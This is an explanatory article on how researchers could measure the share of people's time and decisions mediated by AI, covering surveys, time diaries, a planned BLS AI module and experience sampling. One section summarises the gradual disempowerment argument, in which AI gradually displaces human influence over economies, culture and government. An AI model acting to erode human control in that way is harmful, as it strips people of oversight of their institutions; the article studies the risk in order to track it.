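# Measuring how much of human attention and decision-making AI systems mediate

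## What it means for AI to mediate attention or a decision

An AI system mediates attention or a decision when it helps determine what a person looks at or chooses. For example, a news app ranks the day's stories, a chatbot suggests a treatment to raise with the doctor, and software pays for a hotel room. In each case, the system does some sorting or judging that a person would otherwise have done alone or left to an editor, a friend or a travel agent. Researchers now ask what share of human time and choices passes through such systems, and whether growth in that share would show that people are losing control of their societies.

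Over breakfast on an ordinary weekday, a woman scrolls through a news feed ranked by an AI system. At lunch she searches for the side effects of a new medicine and reads the AI summary without opening any of the links below it. In the afternoon she describes a quarrel with her brother to a chatbot and asks whether she should apologise. In the evening she tells an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them) to find her a flight to Lisbon under a certain price, and the agent picks one and pays for it.

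These uses of AI are no longer unusual. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, they report that six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results and about half said they used chatbots. Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, describes an agent that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. By November, enough travellers were using AI agents to book flights that United Airlines banned the practice, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*).

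### Four degrees of mediation

The four episodes differ in how much the AI system did. In *filtering*, the system decides what reaches a person and in what order, and the person picks from what is left. The feed and the search summary both filter, and the summary also condenses. In *advising*, the system offers a judgement or a recommendation and the person decides, as with the quarrel. In *choosing*, the system decides which option to take. In *acting*, it carries out the choice by paying, sending, signing or deleting. The flight involved both choosing and acting. Attention or a decision counts as AI-mediated if an AI system played any of these four roles in it.

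*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) similarly divides the work that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Each of these functions has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be high on one scale and low on another. The degrees of mediation likewise need not occur in order. A system can make a choice and leave all of the action to the person. In *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the tired author asks a phone where to eat and walks to the place it names.

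For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), researchers collected 2,156 usable written answers about the help people would like from AI in nine kinds of task. Few respondents framed the choice as one between full automation and doing the task themselves. Many wanted the AI system to do most of the work and leave the final commitment to them. One, for example, wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". These answers describe what people want, and they may behave differently when tired. But the answers suggest that a question such as "do you let AI handle your appointments?" would get the same yes from people who had handed over very different things.

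AI can mediate a decision even when a person keeps the final say. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes choosing an advisor to consult from authorising it to act. It also cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept final approval.

The degrees of mediation are not sharply separated, and the distinction between filtering and choosing may be the least sharp. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI system scores and ranks job applicants and a threshold cuts the list. People at a selection meeting then discuss the applicants above the threshold, and a hiring manager picks one. The people at the meeting and the manager exercise real judgement, but no person looks at the applicants below the threshold. The AI system filtered the list from the manager's perspective,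 but it made the decision from the perspective of an applicant it ranked below the threshold.

The line between advice and choice is similarly blurred. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people consult large language models on personal questions, distinguishes asking for material to judge with from asking for the judgement itself. The woman asked whether she ought to apologise, which invites a verdict. She would have kept the judgement for herself if she had asked what her brother might have been feeling, or what people usually weigh before they apologise. Even someone who weighs several options may be choosing from a set that a machine put together. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's contrast between *opting*, meaning a consequential decision that transforms the person who makes it, and merely selecting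 an option. A person can get plenty of options from an AI system and still do little more than select one.

Researchers who want to count AI-mediated decisions have to settle how to describe them before looking at the data. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) proposes a procedure for studies of teaching software. The researcher first names the decision (say, how a pupil proceeds when stuck), then who makes it, then how the software arranges the options. A tutoring program that shows hints automatically after repeated errors controls more of that decision than one where the pupil has to ask, although a crude count would record both as "pupil used AI hint".

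### Attention and decisions

Attention is where a person's time and focus go, and it is naturally measured in minutes. Decisions determine which option a person ends up with, and are naturally counted as individual choices. Filtering by an AI system mostly affects attention, while choosing and acting mostly affect decisions.

AI's mediation of attention and its mediation of decisions can move in opposite directions. The woman spent little time with AI that evening because she had left the fare comparison to her agent, which saved her perhaps an hour. She spent far longer on her feed at breakfast, but afterwards she could have named hardly any decisions she had made there. Time spent with chatbots is therefore a poor proxy for the decisions people leave to AI, and it may become a worse one as agents improve.

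A measure of AI mediation should still count filtering. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what the feed showed them shifted the emotion in their own posts. The shift was very small for each person, but it happened without anyone addressing them or trying to persuade them. The same work cites a randomised study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Because they gave up the whole platform, including contact with friends there, the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

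### The mediation share

The *mediation share* is the AI-mediated part of a person's or a population's time or choices, divided by the whole:

mediation share = AI-mediated minutes (or decisions) ÷ all minutes (or decisions)

Researchers can disagree about both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. Suppose the woman was awake for 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and spent 40 of them on the feed, 5 on the search summary, 15 with the chatbot and 5 instructing the agent. The total is 65 minutes, or 6.8% of her waking time. Counting only the AI tools she opened herself leaves out the feed and the summary, which are *embedded AI*, meaning AI inside another product. The total is then 20 minutes, or 2.1%. If she spent five hours on screens and researchers divide the full 65 minutes by screen time instead of waking time, the share is 21.7%. Depending on these choices, the share for the same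 day ranges from about 2% to 22%.

For decisions, even the total is hard to define, because there is no agreed list of the decisions in a day and a plain count gives choosing a sandwich the same weight as choosing a surgeon. It is also unclear which decisions count as mediated by AI. In the LessWrong post, the writer tried to list the week's decisions and found that the restaurant, a choice between two vendors and an email the AI had rephrased all fell somewhere between decisions the writer had made and ones the writer had only approved.

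### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Much of the demand for this number comes from an argument about the long run in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). The paper's hypothesis, *gradual disempowerment*, is that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any takeover, as AI replaces them in its economy, culture and government. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly imagine a sudden takeover by a system that has outwitted its makers.

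Large institutions serve people partly for explicit reasons, such as voting and the freedom to buy elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues add an implicit reason: economies, cultures and states have needed human participation to function. A firm that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep both reasonably content.

AI then gradually removes the need for human cooperation, as machines become competitive alternatives to people in labour, decision-making, art and companionship. Nobody has to plan this. Each firm, ministry or household replaces a person with a system because the system is cheaper or better, and each replacement makes the institution a little less dependent on people. This weakens the implicit pressure on institutions to serve people, and explicit controls can weaken too, even while elections and markets continue.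 AI may also make institutions more effective at pursuing their existing goals, including goals that already served people badly.

Losses of human influence in one domain then lead to losses in the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people tell, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. A country that hoped to use its politics to repair its economy might find that people had lost influence over its politics too. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which is why they class it as an existential risk.

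Within government, the process might look quite dull. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how systems that retrieve, rank, summarise and draft can shift control without an overt takeover, by affecting what enters the record and what becomes the default. The minister still signs the paper, but AI drafting has made it easy to approve, while checking it still takes a lot of work.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, that institutions treat people decently because they need them. If institutions do so mainly because of law, habit or conscience, then removing that need does less damage than the argument supposes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and another like it. The mediation share would measure the replacement of human judgement, which comes early in the chain, and would reflect any loss of influence only indirectly.

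### Why people want a slow-moving indicator

A process like this has no obvious moment at which to object. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that the erosion is dangerous because no single change looks catastrophic, and they note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that human control might slip too subtly for people to notice before they have ceded their authority, and suggests longitudinal studies, which follow the same thing over years. Twenty years of figures gathered in the same way might show a change in the trend that one year's figure could not, while there was still time to act on it.

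Moon and Boudreaux would count *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement settles an outcome whatever everyone else wants, rather than measure a mediation share. On a hiring panel of three people who vote by majority, any two are decisive. If an AI system takes one of the seats, two of the three possible pairs include it. Their model also covers AI "agenda control", a form of filtering in which the system has no vote but shapes which alternatives reach the people who do. The method suits bodies with known members and rules. It is harder to see how it would apply to one person's decision, such as whether to call her brother.

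Others want measures closer to the actual share of attention and decisions that AI mediates. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers figures on AI's place in the economy, culture and society.

### Five instruments, and how to judge them

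Five kinds of instrument could supply the numbers.

- Surveys ask a sample of people what they use and how often, and time diaries have them set down a whole day in order with start and end times; polling organisations and statistics offices favour both, because a good sample can stand for a country.
- Experience sampling asks people at random moments what they are doing right then, and appeals to psychologists who want to leave as little as possible to memory.
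- Device and browser logs record automatically which apps and pages a person opens and for how long, which recommends them to media researchers who doubt that people can report such things at all.
- AI companies' own records cover the conversations and agent tasks on their services, and the companies' research teams favour them for their scale.
- Classification of conversations uses a language model to sort exchanges by what the person handed over, and its users are mostly researchers who care more about the kind of reliance than about the hours; *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, searched real conversations with AI assistants for signs of disempowerment, and found users who appeared to follow complete AI-written scripts for value-laden personal decisions word for word.

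Comparing these instruments requires three terms from measurement theory, which apply equally to a step counter that a man buys to measure how much he exercises. The counter has *reliability* if measuring the same thing twice gives the same answer, so it should show nearly the same number when he walks the same route on two days. *Convergent validity* is the degree to which two measures of the same thing agree, such as the counter on his wrist and the one in his phone. *Construct validity* concerns whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. If the man cycles to work, the two counters can agree and still be wrong about his exercise, because both miss the cycling.

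A survey about chatbots and a log of chatbot use could agree with each other even though both leave out the news feed. This is a real risk because people think of some technologies much more readily than others when they hear the word "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only 3 or 4% named search engines. One in ten could not say whether they had read an AI search summary.

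The mediation share raises two questions of construct validity. The first is whether the instrument captures AI mediation, including mediation by embedded AI. The second is whether the share captures something about human influence, which it must do if it is to serve as a warning of disempowerment. The share could fail this second test even if the instrument passes the first. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code is not necessarily one in which they are disempowered.

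## The case for surveys and time diaries

The denominator of the mediation share includes everyone's time, including that of the roughly half of American adults who say they do not use chatbots. Official statisticians and labour economists therefore want to start from a random sample of the whole population, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, and ask participants about their whole day. A company that runs a chatbot can count the minutes people spend on its own service, but it has no record of the rest of their day or of people who don't use the service.

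Surveys are valuable partly because they include people who don't use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their tasks they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for. For every task, at most 70% of the workers who do it used AI, and for most tasks fewer than half did. People who do nearly the same work therefore differ widely in whether they use AI at all. This variation can't be measured from conversation records, because they contain only users.

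Researchers can also use surveys to find out what a conversation was for. Bick and colleagues compared their results with the categories that researchers had assigned to chats with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's assistants. More than 15% of the OpenAI chats fell under editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose standard task list includes that task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as drafting a contract or writing up research. Software that sorts chats has the text but usually not the user's job, so it puts much of this work into a few generic categories. Survey researchers can ask people what they do for a living.

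### Counting users

The cheapest survey method is to ask people how often they use AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a random sample of adults: "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" 49% said yes, and 34% of all adults said they used one several times a week or more. Three months later, a centre at Elon University surveyed 1,505 adults, and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of them had used a large language model in the past week.

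The question about the past week gave a figure 16 points higher than the question about "ever" using a chatbot. It should have given the lower figure, because anyone who used a chatbot last week ought to say that they "ever" use one. The surveys differ in date, wording and sample, and each could account for some of the gap.

The date may account for most of the 16-point difference. Edison Research, part of the polling company SSRS, tracks the share of adults who have used any AI platform in the past week. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that this share rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, which would mean 35.6 million new weekly users in three months. If growth was that fast, it could explain 13 of those points.

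The matching 65% figures from Edison and Elon are weaker confirmation than they look. Elon's centre used the SSRS panel for its previous survey, and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) lists the same seven services that Rainie and Anderson report on. The two surveys may share a panel and much of their wording, and so any resulting bias. Growth in use also cannot explain why, in February, Edison's figure for use in the past week was already higher than Pew's figure for use at any time.

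The remaining differences are in wording and sample. Pew asked a yes-or-no question about a type of product. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) instead showed a random sample of 2,021 adults a list of named services and asked which they had used in the past week. Half named at least one. A list helps respondents remember what they have used. Respondents can also pick Copilot from a list if they use it at work but don't think of it as a chatbot.

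Pew also asked about named services, so it is possible to see where the surveys part.

| Service | Pew Research Center, February, "ever use" | Ipsos, March, past week | Rainie and Anderson, May, past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% | 43% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% | 19% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% | 9% |

Pew and Elon nearly agree on ChatGPT but differ widely on Gemini, at 24% and 38% respectively. Google has built Gemini into products that people already had, including its search engine and phones, so some of Elon's respondents may have counted encounters there that Pew's respondents did not. Gemini may also have gained many users that spring.

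One weakness of a list is that careless respondents tick items at random. This hardly affects the figure for ChatGPT, but if one respondent in a hundred ticks Claude by mistake, a true figure of 3% becomes about 4%. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that runs a regular poll with Ipsos, guards against this by including an AI service that does not exist. Before handing over the data, Ipsos removes anyone who claims to have used it.

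Other pollsters' results confirm that the length of the recall period does not predict the answer very well. In September 2025, Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) gave adults a list of everyday activities, such as watching television and reading a newspaper, and 59% ticked asking an AI chatbot a question in the past month. Five months later, Pew got 49% for "ever". For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC asked in November 2025 how often people used AI for personal activities in everyday life, and only 38% said never. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked about specific tasks in April 2026, and 60% said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question. People seem to agree more readily that they have done a particular thing than that they use a particular technology.

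The European figures also have different denominators. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in 2025. The European Central Bank's survey of workers found that 52% used AI, but workers are on average younger than the population, and many have AI tools on their office computers. Neither figure is directly comparable with Pew's American results.

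### Trends in the same survey

The usual advice to ignore the level and watch the trend in one pollster's series works only if the pollster keeps the question the same. Rainie and Anderson present their 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025. But the earlier figure comes from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), for which interviewers asked whether people "ever" used a language model. Of all the adults surveyed, 27% used one several times a week or more and 25% used one less often. The share who had used one in the past week must have been between 27% and 52%, so weekly use rose by between 13 and 38 points.

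Pew changed its wording too. In 2024 it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave it up could truthfully say yes to that question and no to the 2026 one, so the rise from 33% to 49% is probably an underestimate.

Even when a survey question's wording stays the same, respondents may come to interpret it differently. Since 2022 Pew has asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" The share of Americans answering several times a week or more was 56% in December 2022, 49% in February 2024, 57% that August, 63% in June 2025 and 66% in February 2026. The drop between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and February 2024 is much more likely to reflect a change in what people counted as AI than a real decline in their interactions with it. Once chatbots became the obvious example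 of AI, people who had counted spam filters and film recommendations in 2022 may have stopped doing so.

The same question gives a rough idea of how much AI people notice outside chatbots. In February 2026, 66% said they interacted with AI several times a week or more, while 34% used chatbots that often. The 32-point difference must come from other things that people recognise as AI. Like all surveys and time diaries, the question misses AI that people do not recognise and is subject to errors of recall.

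### Who answers

A randomly drawn sample stops being random once people decline to take part. Pew recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses that covers nearly all American households, and 87% of the panel members it invited in February completed the survey. In their published methodology, Gottfried and colleagues also report the earlier losses. Only 12% of people responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those were still active when the survey began. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

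The results still have value because Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, voting and frequency of internet use, among other things. Weighting on internet use helps because people who are rarely online are unlikely to use chatbots. But there is no census of AI use, so nobody can weight on it. If people who like new technology are more willing to fill in online surveys than others of the same age, education and internet habits, every figure above is somewhat too high. Pew's reported margin of error of 1.6 points covers random sampling error but not this possible bias.

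### From users to hours

A count of users is still a long way from a share of time. Someone who asks one question a week and someone who works alongside a chatbot all day each count as one user. Labour economists get closer by asking about duration. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers who used generative AI in the previous week on how many days they used it and roughly how long they spent with it on those days. They multiply the two, add up the results over all workers, and divide by the hours that everyone worked, including those who did not use AI at all:

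share of work hours = hours worked with generative AI ÷ all hours worked

Suppose ten people each work 40 hours over a five-day week. Five never use AI. Three use it for 20 minutes on two days, for a total of 2 hours between them. The other two use it for 2 hours every workday, for a total of 20 hours. A pollster would truthfully report that half of these workers use AI, but the group uses it for only 22 of its 400 working hours, or 5.5%, and two people account for 20 of those 22 hours.

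The real figures are about that size. In a November 2025 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the economists estimated that American workers spent 5.7% of all work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. This is a mediation share with a proper denominator, although it covers only paid work and only AI that people knowingly used.

The survey behind these estimates, the Real-Time Population Survey, does not use random sampling, which makes it a slightly awkward example to cite in favor of that method. Bick and colleagues pay Qualtrics, a commercial company, for respondents from its panel of about 15 million people who signed up online. They set quotas so that each wave of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 resembles the country in sex, age, education, income and other characteristics. They then weight the answers by *raking*, which means adjusting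 the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeating the cycle until all of them match.

The economists defend the survey on the grounds that its results are accurate where they can be checked. It closely matches government household surveys on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which the economists used in choosing the sample. Its figure for ChatGPT use also agreed with an earlier one from a survey that sampled addresses at random. These are good checks, but they are more convincing about work than about AI, since people who answer online questionnaires for a dollar or two might have ordinary jobs and still be unusually comfortable with chatbots. The one direct check on AI use concerned whether people used ChatGPT, so it could not show whether the hours they reported were right.

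Since August 2025 the same survey has also measured tasks. The government's occupational database lists 2,040 detailed activities, too many to ask anyone about, so the survey first identifies a person's occupation and then shows the ten activities the database ranks as most important for it. Workers tick the activities that are part of their own job, and then those for which they regularly use generative AI.

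This yields an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it. About two in five detailed tasks have a rate above 20%. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The rates are highest for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and for dealing with people or equipment directly.

A task is closer to a decision than an hour is, so this approach might help measure the decision-making half of the mediation share, which minutes measure badly. At present, a worker's tick beside a task doesn't show whether the AI system mostly supplied material, recommended something or made the decision, but a survey could easily ask this for each ticked task.

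### How a time diary works

People can tell an interviewer how long they usually spend on an activity, but their estimates are often vague and can add up to more than 24 hours a day. A time diary prevents such totals because it divides the 24 hours among the day's activities.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has collected such diaries continuously since 2003. According to the handbook page for BLS's *American Time Use Survey*, an interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over and begins by asking, "At 4 a.m. yesterday, what were you doing?" The interviewer then works forward through the next 24 hours without a script. Interviewers may help people remember, press for detail or steer them away from long stories, and they keep repeating the word "yesterday" so that people don't describe a typical day instead. For most activities, they also record where the person was and who else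 was there.

After the call, two coders independently give each activity a six-digit code, and a third person settles any disagreement. The first two digits stand for one of 17 major categories, such as household activities or education, and each later pair narrows the category further. Making the bed, for example, is coded 020101, for household activities (02), housework (01) and interior cleaning (01).

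BLS chooses the day as well as the person. BLS's *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* explains that half of the sample reports on a weekday and half on a Saturday or Sunday, to get enough diaries for each, and that weights later restore the proper balance. In a 2001 trial, the agency let people who had missed their assigned day report on another one. The response rate rose by about four percentage points, but there were too many Wednesdays and too few Fridays, so the agency dropped the idea. If people use chatbots mostly at work, letting them pick their own day could distort the measured share of AI mediation, because some days would be overrepresented.

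From the finished diaries, BLS calculates average time in an activity by weighting each person's minutes:

average minutes in an activity = sum of (weight × minutes) ÷ sum of weights

Time diaries would provide everything needed to calculate the mediation share if each one showed which minutes involved AI. Researchers could divide the weighted AI minutes by the weighted waking minutes. Sleep has its own code, so they could subtract it exactly. Diaries are also the only instrument that would let them change the denominator to working hours, leisure or time spent on housework without collecting new data.

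Diary interviews are hard to get. Between 2021 and 2023, an average of 35.7% of eligible people took part, giving about 8,520 diaries a year. This response rate is more than ten times Pew's cumulative rate, but the two are not comparable because BLS draws its sample from households that have already completed eight interviews for another government survey, and it does not count those who dropped out earlier. The people BLS fails to reach may well be busier, and their use of AI could be quite different.

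A sample of 8,520 diaries is plenty for estimating a national average. If 20% of people used AI on the diary day, the margin of error would be a little under one percentage point either way, before allowing for the survey weights. But one day is a very poor guide to a single person's habits, since somebody who used a chatbot for three hours that day may not use one again for a week. A diary survey can therefore track a population over the years but cannot reliably identify heavy users.

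### An hour with a chatbot, as the coders would see it

Suppose a man spends an hour one evening planning a family trip with a chatbot while the television is on, and an interviewer calls the next day. The BLS survey records one main activity at a time, so if he mentions both, the interviewer asks which was the main one. Interviewers ask separately about looking after children, because people so often do it alongside something else, but not about television or software.

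The code depends on how he describes the hour. These are the categories in BLS's *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025) that he might land in:

| What he gives as the main activity | Code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Planning our holiday | 020902 | Household and personal organisation and planning |
| Comparing prices for flights | 070201 | Comparison shopping |
| Using the computer | 120308 | Computer use for leisure |
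| Watching television | 120303 | Television and movies |

The record will show either holiday planning or television, depending on which he says he was doing. It won't show the chatbot in either case. Even if he mentions it and the interviewer types that in word for word, the coders have no code for it.

BLS deliberately has coders classify what a person was doing rather than the tool they used. A couple who planned a trip with brochures in 2003, a search engine in 2013 and a chatbot in 2026 would get the same code each time, so economists can compare the three years. The lexicon codes making a shopping list on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as household planning, comparing car prices on it as comparison shopping, and listening to the news on it as listening to the radio. As a result, nobody can use these codes to add up the time Americans spend with Alexa.

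Time diaries also don't separate out time spent on AI-ranked feeds. Checking Facebook or Instagram counts as computer use for leisure, along with designing a website and burning CDs, while watching YouTube videos counts as television. Diaries record work in even less detail. A morning at the office normally becomes a single entry for work at one's main job, regardless of the tasks or software involved.

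A better activity code would not capture what agents do. If the man's agent buys the tickets at three in the morning, he will correctly record in his diary that he was asleep at that hour.

### The proposed AI module

To fill part of this gap, BLS announced in July 2026 that it plans to add questions on AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces much of the official notice. In the notice, BLS argues that existing federal surveys collect at most limited information on technology, and that none links AI use to a continuous 24-hour record. BLS also wants to record early patterns while habits are still changing.

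The module is meant to show whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. Researchers could then compare AI use across demographic groups and occupations, and see how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure. BLS would publish the individual records, with names removed, so that anyone could analyze them.

As of July, the plan still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must approve federal questionnaires. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) describes the notice as part of the consultation before clearance. The public had until 8 September to comment on issues including whether the questions would be useful and the method was sound.

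How much the module adds will depend on whether it asks about AI use by the person in general or during each activity in the diary, which the stated aims do not specify. If the interviewer asks only whether someone uses AI tools and what for, economists could find that AI users spend, say, half an hour more a day at work than non-users of the same age and education. That comparison would be useful, but it would not show how many of those minutes involved AI, so the mediation share would still lack a numerator.

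The alternative is to go back through the diary and ask which activities involved AI. BLS interviewers already do something similar for eldercare, asking whether any of the day's activities were care for someone with a condition related to ageing. If they did this for AI, the man's hour would still be coded as holiday planning but would also be marked as involving a chatbot. The historical series would be preserved, and dividing the marked minutes by the total minutes recorded would give the first mediation share to cover the full day for a whole country.

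Time is the obvious obstacle, since BLS limits modules to five minutes, or fifteen seconds per entry for a diary with twenty entries. Interviewers could ask one question about the whole list, as they do with eldercare, or ask about a few activities chosen at random. An earlier module on well-being did the latter, asking people how they had felt during three activities from their day. Random selection would give a sound national average from far fewer questions, though each person's total would be unknown.

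The wording will also need care. When BLS tested the question "Who was with you?", some people thought it meant who was nearby, and others thought it meant who had joined in. Interviewers now ask who was in the room, or who accompanied the person. "Did you use AI?" is at least as ambiguous. One respondent would count the summary above search results, while another would count only ChatGPT. BLS requires a comprehension test before it adds any module, and for this one the test may be as informative as the survey. If people cannot agree on whether a navigation app is AI, it would be better to ask about named tools and let researchers decide later which to include.

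The diary has used the same method for more than twenty years, which suits it to tracking slow change, but the AI questions would run only in 2027 and 2028 unless BLS renewed them. Two years is a short time for revealing a slow change, so the renewal probably matters more than the first year's results to anyone who wants the mediation share as an early warning.

### Time-use surveys in Britain and Europe

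Britain's Office for National Statistics already publishes diary data faster than this. Its *Time use in the UK* (2026), released on 22 October, contains one dataset for 2025 and another for 2026. The office describes them as average daily time spent on activities such as paid work, unpaid housework, care, travel and entertainment, and mentions neither AI nor devices. As in America, someone who planned a trip with a chatbot would presumably count only as having planned a trip.

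European time diaries would capture this case better than American ones. Under Eurostat's guidelines for national time-use surveys, people fill in the diary themselves in ten-minute slots, with room for a main activity and a parallel one, so the man could enter both the holiday planning and the television. The United Kingdom Time Use Survey of 2014–15 also had a column where people marked whether they were using a smartphone, tablet or computer, whatever else they were doing. He would have entered planning as the main activity, television as the parallel one, and a mark for the device, and a similar column for AI would have needed only one more tick.

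## The case for asking people at random moments

Someone who fills in a time diary has to remember yesterday. Experience sampling keeps such errors of memory to a minimum, as Riediger (2009) argues in *Experience Sampling*. Psychologists send signals to a person's phone, usually for a week or more, and the person answers a few questions on the spot. (Researchers call these signals prompts, which have nothing to do with the prompts people type into a chatbot.)

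The method seems well suited to AI use, much of which is brief. A man who glances at an AI search summary while cooking will probably have forgotten it by the next morning, but he can report it if his phone buzzes while he is reading. In *Measuring Time Use in Surveys*, Sonnenberg, Riediger and colleagues (2012) compared ordinary survey questions about time use with experience sampling. Their 433 participants, aged 14 to 86, each reported what they were doing at 54 moments on average. The researchers concluded that short survey questions are good enough for long activities such as paid work, but left open which method is better for short, sporadic ones.

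The psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson developed the method in the 1970s, when participants carried electronic pagers. According to Cobb and Gross's *Assessing Users’ Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, one of the earliest examples was a study of what adolescents typically do with their time.

### From answers to a share of the day

If prompts arrive at random and evenly across the waking day, every waking minute has the same chance of selection. The proportion of "yes" answers then estimates the proportion of time:

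share of waking time ≈ prompts answered "yes" ÷ all prompts answered

People asked at random moments don't have to estimate how many minutes they spend with AI. The woman who spent 65 of her 960 waking minutes with AI would say yes to about 7 prompts in 100 over many such days.

Covering the whole waking day can be difficult. *Momentary solitude and affective experiences* used five prompts a day for seven days, each at a random time within its own two-hour block. Five blocks cover ten hours, so no prompt can arrive during the other six hours of a 16-hour waking day, and a study of AI use with this schedule could miss people who talk to a chatbot in bed. Cobb and Gross instead asked participants when they would get up and go to sleep, divided the time between into 90-minute intervals, and sent one prompt at a random time in each. This covers the day much better but interrupts people ten or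 eleven times, and their participants did it for only one day.

### Random prompts and event prompts

Researchers can also ask people for a report whenever a particular event occurs, such as opening an AI app. In the diary study for *Generative Confidants* (2026), people answered questions about individual chats, including why they had sought support from AI in that situation. Dscout, which sells research tools, intercepted 2,000 people as they arrived at an AI site and asked to follow along.

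Event prompts are good for learning why people turn to AI, but they can't produce a mediation share. Every report in such a sample involves AI, so there is no record of the rest of the day to divide by. People also don't think of opening a news feed as using AI, so they don't notice the event that should trigger a report. Cobb and Gross cite a study of snacking in which the two approaches gave similar results for the energy in a snack but different results for how much people ate in a day, which is the kind of total a mediation share depends on.

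Random prompts seldom catch rare events. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (2025) describes a study that sent 12 prompts a day for five days, and only 2.9% of the answers indicated high stress. People choose a surgeon much less often than they feel stressed. Researchers studying how AI affects major decisions would do better to have people report those decisions as they make them.

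### What to ask

Three questions could cover both attention and decisions:

1. When your phone buzzed, which of these were you using? (A social media or news feed; an AI summary on a search page; a chatbot; an AI agent; none of these; I don't know.)
2. What was the last thing you chose or decided in the past half hour, however small? (A few words, or "nothing".)
3. What part did AI play in that choice? (None; it determined which options I saw; it recommended one; it picked one; it carried out the choice; I don't know.)

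The answers to the first question can be used to estimate the AI-mediated share of waking time, either counting or excluding the feed. The third question is based on the four degrees of mediation, and respondents could tick more than one.

The half-hour limit in the second question is meant to reduce a bias toward decisions followed by long gaps, since random prompts tend to fall in those gaps. Without the limit, a woman who chooses a film at eight and watches it until ten would report that choice in response to any prompt in those two hours, while almost all of the twenty choices she made in ten minutes at the supermarket would go unrecorded. The limit doesn't entirely remove the bias, because she would still report only the latest of her supermarket choices.

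Three questions per prompt is probably close to the maximum. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) reports that researchers who prompt people often about their phone use typically ask one question each time, and it recommends including an explicit "I don't know" option. In *Development and validation of single-item experience sampling measures of wellbeing in teens*, Kral, Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues (2026) aim for a few items that take about a minute.

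### How precise the answer would be

Suppose 200 people answer 35 prompts each, and 5% of the 7,000 answers are "yes". If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But someone who works with a chatbot all day will say yes again and again, and each repetition adds little information. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

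The intraclass correlation is a measure of how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the answers of two strangers, and 1 if each person always gives the same answer. Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, found a value of 0.24 in phone logs of teenagers' time on social media. With that value:

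design effect = 1 + 34 × 0.24 ≈ 9.2

effective number of answers = 7,000 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 760

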